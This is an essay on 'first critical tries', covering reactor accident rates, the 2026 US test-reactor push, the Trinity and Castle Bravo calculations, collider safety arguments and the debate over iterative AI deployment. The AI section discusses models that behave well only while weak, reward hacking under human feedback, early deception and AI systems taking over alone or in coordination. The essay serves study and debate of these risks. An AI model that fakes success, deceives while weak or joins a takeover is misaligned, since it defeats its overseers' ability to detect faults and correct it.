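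The study covered only American light-water reactors, so it did not apply to Chernobyl, a different type built under different rules. It had also warned that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe break regulators had focused on, which is close to what happened at Three Mile Island. The third accident, at Fukushima in 2011, followed a tsunami, which Benjamin and colleagues treat as a known risk. Counting only Fukushima gives 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. The analysts did fairly well on the failures they had listed, but their total was too low because the list was incomplete. Their stated uncertainty was also too small, as an official review had concluded in 1978.

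Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the study's rate had been right for all the world's reactors, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's figure. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one event. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting cores instead of accidents gives five in 15,000, or 1 in 3,000, and Fermi would add another if counted as a commercial reactor.

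It is hard even to show that reactors became safer. After Three Mile Island, US operators founded their own inspection body and the NRC ordered extensive changes. The accident rate looks lower later on, with two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000. But if the risk had never changed, there would still have been about an 18% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first 4,000. Smaller faults, such as stuck valves and unplanned shutdowns, are better evidence because they are common enough to count.

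### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

The United States has recently tried to reward speed again, with much smaller reactors. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, directing the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal that each would reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 (*Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, Federal Register, 2025). That left less than 14 months, while research reactors typically take at least two years to build.

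The department chose 11 projects from ten companies and gave them no money. Instead, it offered faster approval under its own authority, without requiring an NRC licence. Four reactors met the deadline.

| Reactor | Company | Critical in 2026 | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Emery County, Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
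| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |

Aalo finished about 20 minutes after midnight on the last day. The result surprised many people in the industry, and the Department of Energy (2026) presented it as proof that regulatory reform can speed up innovation. By then the target had become slightly less strict. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) had described reactors outside the national laboratories, but only Valar's reactor was outside them. Deployable Energy's reactor came through a successor scheme that the department set up in March 2026.

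Criticality is also much easier to reach than useful power. Engineers describe a chain reaction by a number k, the ratio of fissions in one generation to those in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is exactly 1. According to the trade magazine POWER (2026), Aalo's staff added fuel a little at a time and compared the neutron readings with their model's predictions until k reached 1. All four reactors first reached criticality at *zero power*, meaning they produced almost no heat.

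This limits the damage a failure can do. Fuel melts because radioactive material in it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A large reactor running at 3,000 MW of heat still gives off about 200 MW just after shutdown, enough to melt the core if the pumps fail. Ward 250 had an initial test rating of 100 kW, according to POWER, so even after a long run at that level it would give off about 6 or 7 kW just after shutdown, roughly as much as three electric kettles. The amount of radioactive material that could escape also depends on the power at which the reactor has run and for how long. A reactor that has run for only a few hours at zero power contains very little of it.

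People near a zero-power reactor are less well protected. "Zero power" describes how operators intend to run the reactor, but a mistake with the control rods can push the power far higher for a fraction of a second. In 1961, at what is now Idaho National Laboratory, someone pulled a rod too far out of a small Army reactor called SL-1 during maintenance, and the explosion killed all three people present. Such an accident is terrible, but others can still investigate it and build again.

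Cheap tests at this scale also let developers iterate. In November 2025, Valar used an earlier test core to try 10 critical and 26 subcritical arrangements in about a week. Aalo is testing its nuclear core and its liquid-sodium cooling system separately before combining them. This keeps early failures small, but Benjamin and colleagues warn that tests of separate parts tend to miss accidents caused by complex interactions between them. Aalo can't test for those interactions until the complete machine is assembled.

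The dispute is mainly about the rules. To meet the deadline, officials rewrote more than a dozen of the department's internal orders and shared them with the companies but not the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). They cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with a single 23-page one. They removed the principle that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. They also dropped the requirement that each critical safety system have a named engineer who understands it. They replaced a ban on radioactive discharges into public sewers, which had some exceptions, with wording that such discharges "should be avoided".

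Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused officials of "taking a wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another Three Mile Island. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump fired, objected to the secrecy and doubted that vaguer rules would save time, because companies would find it harder to tell how to comply. The department replied that it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported in February that the department had since posted the orders on a public website.

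Some of these changes have little to do with rare disasters. The principle on radiation doses mostly concerns small, predictable exposures, and Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under President Biden, thinks it is worth reconsidering, though she criticised the secrecy. Losing the named engineers matters more, because part of their job was to spot odd readings in a safety system. The new orders also require fewer records and raise the radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. A programme meant to learn from its failures should keep more records and investigate at lower doses while its reactors are small and its mistakes do less harm.

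Since July the companies have moved towards higher power. Valar began raising Ward 250's output in June and used it to power a computer chip on 1 July, according to the newsletter *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026). Oklo's Groves-1 reactor in Texas went critical on 5 August, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November. Oklo has had operators wear eye-tracking glasses during a start-up, which could help it design a better control room than the one at Three Mile Island (Oklo, 2026). Seven new small reactors had gone critical this year by late November, including two government-site experiments outside the pilot scheme, according to *Seven Down, Three To Go* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor that it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027.

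The next licensing decisions will show whether regulators infer too much from test reactors. Since 25 November, companies applying for a commercial licence have been able to use data from reactors that the department has already approved and tested. The NRC aims to review a new design in about 18 months, compared with almost 42 for one earlier small reactor. Applicants must still account for anything that has changed since the test, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that this is a shortcut. Reusing measurements of how a core behaves makes sense, but a test run without an accident is much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Another company, Radiant, plans a test campaign equivalent to 60 days at full power. Completing it without an accident would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 18 accidents a year.

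Some of this resembles the 1960s too. Aalo had finished the earthworks for its next reactor, a 10 MW power plant, before its test reactor went critical, and it hopes to sell stations made of five such units. But one 10 MW plant puts far less at risk than 70 GW. Customers would repeat the old mistake if they ordered hundreds of units before the first few had run for some years. That may be some way off, since experts cited in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) said that meaningful supplies of electricity could still be years away.

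### The deaths from coal

Caution about reactors has also led to deaths, because utilities that didn't build them often burned coal. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity (plausible range 6 to 98). A 1 GW coal station running 70% of the time produces about 6 TWh a year, so on their central estimate it causes about 150 deaths a year in normal operation.

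The same arithmetic works for reactor accidents. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2005 estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. If every core-melt accident killed 4,000 people, the observed rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years would mean an average of 0.8 deaths per reactor-year. Other estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher, but even 100,000 deaths per accident would give only 20. The Reactor Safety Study could have been wrong by a factor of ten without changing whether coal or nuclear power kills more people. This comparison leaves out the evacuated towns around Chernobyl and Fukushima and the enormous cost of cleaning up, but it also leaves out coal's effect on the climate.

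Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal, and had caused about 4,900 deaths. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million more deaths could have been avoided if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as they did at first. His figure depends on a trend that may never have been real, since General Electric and Westinghouse were selling some of those cheap early reactors at a loss.

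The loss is hard to estimate for the United States. Utilities ordered more than 220 GW of reactors by 1975 and completed roughly half. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply in the mid-1970s, so the country never needed much of the rest. If coal replaced 25 GW of the uncompleted capacity, the central estimate implies about 3,700 deaths a year, nearly as many as the United Nations-backed figure for Chernobyl's total death toll. Accident investigators don't look into those deaths, because nobody can tell which patients with heart or lung disease would otherwise have lived.

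This is a strong argument for building reactors, but a weaker one for how American utilities built them. Gillespie and colleagues regard rising costs as the main reason new orders stopped for three decades, and the rush to order large, untried designs probably contributed to those costs. A slower start might have left the country with more reactors and less coal. South Korea, which began later and repeated a few standard designs, kept its construction costs lower and more predictable.

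## Nuclear weapons tests: calculations that had to be right before the first trial

Operators of a small test reactor can approach a chain reaction slowly and stop if the neutron readings look wrong. Bomb designers cannot build up to an explosion gradually or stop it partway. Before the first atomic test in 1945, and again before a large hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American physicists had to predict from theory how much harm an explosion could do. They were right in 1945, but the 1954 bomb was more than twice as powerful as they expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands.

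### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility with colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Its heat might make light nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, or join together, which also releases energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. The first test would then have been a first critical try, and some researchers now worry that very powerful AI will involve one too.

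Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the possibility of a runaway reaction with his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that they thought experiments would be necessary to rule it out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that such a reaction was very unlikely. But when the laboratory exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

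The calculation that people usually cite dates from the year after the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a secret report, which the government declassified in 1979. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat, so they compared the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy release.

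If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out.

To estimate the energy release, they concentrated on nitrogen, the main component of air. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electron volts, the most that the likely reactions could give. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the physical size of the nuclei, as if any two that touched would fuse. They also repeated the estimate with the electrical repulsion between nuclei included, which makes fusion much rarer at lower temperatures.

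The reaction loses energy through electrons. Fragments from each fusion collide with other nuclei and heat them. The nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when hot. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but not always by much. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who notes that the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at the worst temperature, which the three physicists found uncomfortably low. If the fusion rate had been 60% higher than they assumed, the gains there would have matched the losses. But that temperature was tens of billions of degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei hardly ever get close enough to fuse.

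Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists used an accelerator built at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, which turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In the 1970s scientists at the Livermore laboratory looked for conditions under which a nuclear fire could spread. They found that the oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that it would take a bomb more than 100,000 times as powerful as any ever built.

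It is less clear how confident people were in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that the matter had been "absolutely clear" before the test. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question by then and was playing down some lingering concern. Compton seems to have been the most worried. Teller recalled in an interview published by Web of Stories that Compton had used the danger as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations.

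In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said he had decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, according to Nautilus. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times lower. Bethe publicly denied that there had been any chance. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated either number, because an energy balance like the one in the 1946 report gives a ratio, not a probability.

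Taken at face value, a limit of three in a million is not obviously cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

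The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was mostly lithium-7, and in the usual account the designers treated it as inert. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 too, which also produces tritium and releases another neutron that can cause further reactions. A hydrogen bomb is full of fast neutrons, and much of the lithium-7 therefore acted as fuel.

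Physicists had paid some attention to lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that one of the first journal articles on the subject appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate of how often fast neutrons would make tritium from lithium-7 by one route was about seven times too low. By July, Los Alamos had produced a new estimate, mostly from existing measurements.

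Fallout from the explosion spread over 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometres) and reached several inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 island residents received excessive doses. The authorities evacuated the atolls of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, were also exposed, and one of them died.

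The harm continued for decades. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the projected share was 55%. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985, after learning that the atoll was still contaminated.

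The weapons programme survived the Bravo failure and even benefited from it, because the bomb worked and its designers learned something important about their fuel. The islanders and the fishermen bore most of the harm. Public anger about the test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

A correct yield prediction might not have protected everyone, because the fallout also depended on the winds. Forecasters had prepared for Bravo partly by scaling up fallout measurements from an earlier Nevada explosion that was thousands of times smaller.

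### Telling a good calculation from a bad one

Capable physicists made both predictions, and both depended on a reaction that nobody had measured properly. The predictions differed mainly in what the physicists assumed in place of the missing measurement. For nitrogen, they assumed the fastest fusion they thought possible, so better data would probably make the result more reassuring, as the Oak Ridge measurements did. If Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 would not contribute to the explosion, better data could only increase the predicted yield. Someone could have noticed this before the test without knowing the true values.

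Only 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. If the planners had instead assumed the worst and treated all of the lithium as equally good fuel, simple scaling would have raised a prediction of 6 megatons to 15 (6 ÷ 0.4). The exact match with the actual yield is a coincidence, because yield does not rise in proportion to the amount of active lithium. But even such a crude upper limit would have been a reason to clear a larger area.

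The ignition question was also easier, because the physicists needed to know only which of two rates was larger. If their nitrogen figure had been too low by a factor of seven, like the published estimate for lithium-7, the margin of 1.6 would have disappeared. But the margin was that small only at a temperature thousands of times higher than the bomb could reach. Bravo's planners, however, needed an actual number, and people's safety depended on it.

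Neither check can reveal a process that nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered other reactions, including ones involving hydrogen from water vapour, but they admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way. The lithium-7 reaction was easier to find than an unknown process of that kind. Los Alamos needed about four months to produce its new estimate, mostly from existing data, though by then researchers knew which reaction to examine. A programme judged by how soon it tests its next bomb has little reason to spend four months looking for a problem that may not exist.

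### When the argument itself may be wrong

If nobody can afford even one failure, testing can't supply the odds, and people have to rely on an argument that the failure is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculated in this way is correct only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is then

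P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

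| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Comparing the first two rows shows that a more reassuring number in the report makes almost no difference here. Having other people check the argument helps much more, as does finding a separate reason to think the world would be safe even if the argument failed.

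Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. A calculation can contain a slip, like the mixture of metric and imperial units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. A model can leave something out, as in their example of Castle Bravo. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because he calculated it from the planet's heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

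The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is a rough guide at best for safety reports on possible global disasters, which probably get more careful reading than an average medical paper but can also have longer and more speculative arguments.

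By the same formula, if the ignition argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk would stay below Compton's reported limit of three in a million only if the risk given a flaw was below 0.3%. Bethe would no doubt have put that risk far lower, because the bomb was so much cooler than the dangerous temperature. But that is a judgement about physics that cannot be derived from the energy balance alone.

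### Two particle colliders

Physicists faced the same problem when they planned to collide particles at very high energies. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, critics worried that it might create strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they had converted the whole Earth.

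The first defence was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce. But a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and may pass through harmlessly. Two beams that collide head-on can create a slow product, which has more time to react with surrounding matter.

In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues therefore analysed cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how often strangelets could be destroying them. From this, they put the risk from the collider below 2 in a billion per year.

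Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The possibility of error then matters more than the stated risk unless the chance of disaster, given an error, is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The safety case contained a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can only exist on planets that have survived, so they would all see an unbroken record of safety even if such disasters were common. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion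 per year.

This episode supports both sides. The experts had missed something important, and the collider had run for years with a defective safety argument. But correcting the argument made the collider look even safer. A flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion, so the risk of catastrophe when the argument is flawed may be tiny. That risk is also the least known number in the formula.

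At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the main worry was that the Large Hadron Collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
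- If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so its survival suggests that they are harmless.
- If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed very dense stars, which astronomers can still see.

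Ord and colleagues thought this structure was much stronger than a single chain of reasoning. If three arguments each had a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The failures were probably not completely independent, since the same two physicists wrote all three arguments and relied on some of the same physics.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) in a talk at Oxford. No human argument can support that figure as a total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater.

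Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people then on Earth, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a total risk below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without a further argument, and said that the safety report should not settle the question. CERN's collider began colliding protons in 2009 without any such disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

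### How low should the bar be?

Physicists may fairly object that this method could stop any experiment, even dropping a pencil, since that might also destroy the world if everyone is wrong about physics. A critic can imagine a new flaw in an afternoon, and ruling it out may take years.

Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could be fatal, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works less well for colliders than for pencils, because people have proposed specific mechanisms for a collider disaster, and it doesn't say how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts. They also accept that their own argument could be flawed, but show that this changes little. Even with a 90% chance that readers should trust the report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10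 million.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends a low threshold for taking a danger seriously. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The two sides of such a dispute have unequal burdens of proof, because dismissing a real threat of total disaster does far more harm than investigating a false alarm. Price was writing about AI, but the principle applies equally well to Teller's question in 1942.

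Price also considers the objection known as *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone can demand almost anything by threatening a large enough harm, however unlikely. Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. By that standard, Teller's concern would have carried more weight than one from a stranger with no relevant expertise. The standard helps less when experts disagree, or when the only people able to judge an experiment are those who want to run it.

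Investigating a danger on slight evidence is much easier to defend than stopping the work on the same evidence. The ignition calculation took a few physicists' time and did not delay the Trinity test. Waiting for an accelerator that could measure nitrogen fusion would have delayed the test by years, during a war.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide for deciding whether to go ahead. It has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price would treat that rate as an upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Compton's reported limit of three in a million was 30 times higher. If the calculations had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to meet Price's limit. The Trinity bomb probably met that standard, because it could not heat the air to anywhere near the dangerous temperature,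 but in July 1945 nobody had the measurements to confirm this.

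## Frontier AI: the dispute over learning from deployed systems

Physicists had to rely mostly on calculation to settle whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because they could not have recovered from a failed test. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, can run as many tests as they like on systems too weak to do great harm. They train a model, deploy it and correct what goes wrong, and this works for most faults. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. People disagree about whether the same approach will keep working for alignment once a failure could be irreversible.

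### OpenAI's case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI calls its method *iterative deployment*. It releases successively stronger systems and uses what goes wrong with each to make the next safer.

In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it began learning from deployed systems. In 2019 it feared that people would use GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, for purposes such as phishing emails, so it released versions in stages. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It offered the stronger GPT-3 only as an online service, which brought in money and let OpenAI restrict access if people found harmful uses. Publishing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded, whereas a company can change or close an online service.

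OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest case for learning from deployed systems. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump, which would have made today's systems useful mainly for practising extreme caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, because laboratory tests can't show everything that happens in real-world use. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

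OpenAI qualifies this in the same text, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and accepting that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It might then test them in secure settings, offer them only to trusted users, or release tools the models developed instead of the models themselves.

OpenAI doesn't rely on iteration for every kind of harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the dangers the company prepares for in advance, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework requires safeguards before release for a model that could worsen existing routes to severe harm. For a model that could open up entirely new routes, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

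Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the March 2025 text. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought the text biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-2 do differ. In 2024 it described GPT-2's staged release as a way to learn at each step, but a year later it used GPT-2 as its example of the old, extremely cautious approach.

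Brundage's complaint about evidence matters more than the history, because people rarely have incontrovertible evidence of a rare failure before it happens. A company that waited for such evidence would go ahead with most of the models that carry a small chance of disaster. OpenAI had earlier left itself more room to stop. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it promised to act as if the risks were existential and to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

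### Two lost spacecraft

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, accepts that early systems teach useful lessons. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), he argues that those lessons may not be enough on the first critical try, and uses two NASA missions to explain why.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected something to go wrong eventually, so they had designed it to receive new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

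NASA could repair many faults over the radio link, but not a fault in the link itself. AI developers who rely on retraining a model or switching it off would have the same problem if a fault led the model to interfere with either.

Mars Observer cost $813m and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact 11 months later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the long weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Without the lessons of earlier probes, Mars Observer would have failed much sooner, but NASA hadn't learned enough from them to prevent the loss.

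Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers face a much wider gap of this kind. They can experiment only on systems whose failures people would survive, but would then have to apply the results to a *superintelligence*, a system far more intelligent than people, whose failure could kill everyone. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, even if their character never changes, because a dishonest person can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, a capable AI system might behave well while it was too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

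One reply is that developers get many tries because they build many models. But Yudkowsky points out that the founder of a shoe company can redesign a shoe dozens of times and still get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Gradual progress, which is central to OpenAI's case, doesn't guarantee enough time for corrections either. France spent the 1930s fortifying its borders according to the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where the defences were thin. Although they crossed one unit at a time, France could not rebuild its defences before the last unit was through.

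These examples show that serious, well-run projects can fail at the first real trial, but not how often they do. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars succeeded, and that lander, Viking 1, worked for years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky expects far worse odds with AI for separate reasons. He argues that researchers understand what happens inside current models much less well than NASA understood conditions in space, and that they have no well-founded design for a superintelligence that ought to be safe if nothing surprising happens. The case for pessimism depends more on these claims about AI than on the history of spaceflight.

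### When training hides the fault

Iteration can also break down while all failures are still survivable, if people stop noticing them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that a common way of training AI models may hide failures from people.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the money by fixing errors or by writing software that fails silently. With silent failures, the dashboard shows fewer errors while the product gradually gets worse for customers. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's engineer, who neglected work that nobody could measure, these developers make the measurement unreliable.

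In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate what a model does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This removes many faults that the raters can see, but it also favours behaviour that only looks good. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which made it look to an observer as if it had succeeded. The system did not need to be very capable or intend to deceive anyone. Human raters consistently overlook certain mistakes, and training selects for those. An organisation that keeps training until it sees no more problems may therefore be left with a system whose remaining faults are hard to detect.

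Trial and error is also slow to find harms that nobody thinks to look for, or that take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm it did to people's minds became clear only after decades of widespread use. No laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed it.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it treats iteration as something that either works or fails, when it might work to varying degrees, one of which is good enough for survival. Human feedback could then help developers reach that threshold, even if it hid some faults. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers should concentrate on the hidden ones. That is a sensible way to divide research, but it isn't a reason to think the hidden faults will be fatal. Wentworth puts the probability that relying on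 iteration would fail for AGI close to 1, and admits that this rests mainly on intuitions from examples like the ones above. Those intuitions don't seem strong enough to support so high a figure.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from ordinary research, including much trial and error, before any critical try. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, adds that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers some chances to correct them.

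Christiano and Marks were both responding to an essay Yudkowsky published in 2022. The 2026 essay is clearer that people do learn something from earlier failures, so Christiano has less to object to on this point. But it doesn't answer Marks's objection, because researchers could learn a great deal from clumsy early deception.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. He also asks whether every critical try has to happen. In his account, a critical try begins when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People's safety then depends on what the systems choose to do rather than on the limits of their abilities. Carlsmith considers four ways that situation could arise.

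| Situation | What would lead to disaster | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system could take over alone | That system tries | Fairly good if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems could take over together | They all try, and they coordinate | Worse, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others, though they could limit how the systems communicate |
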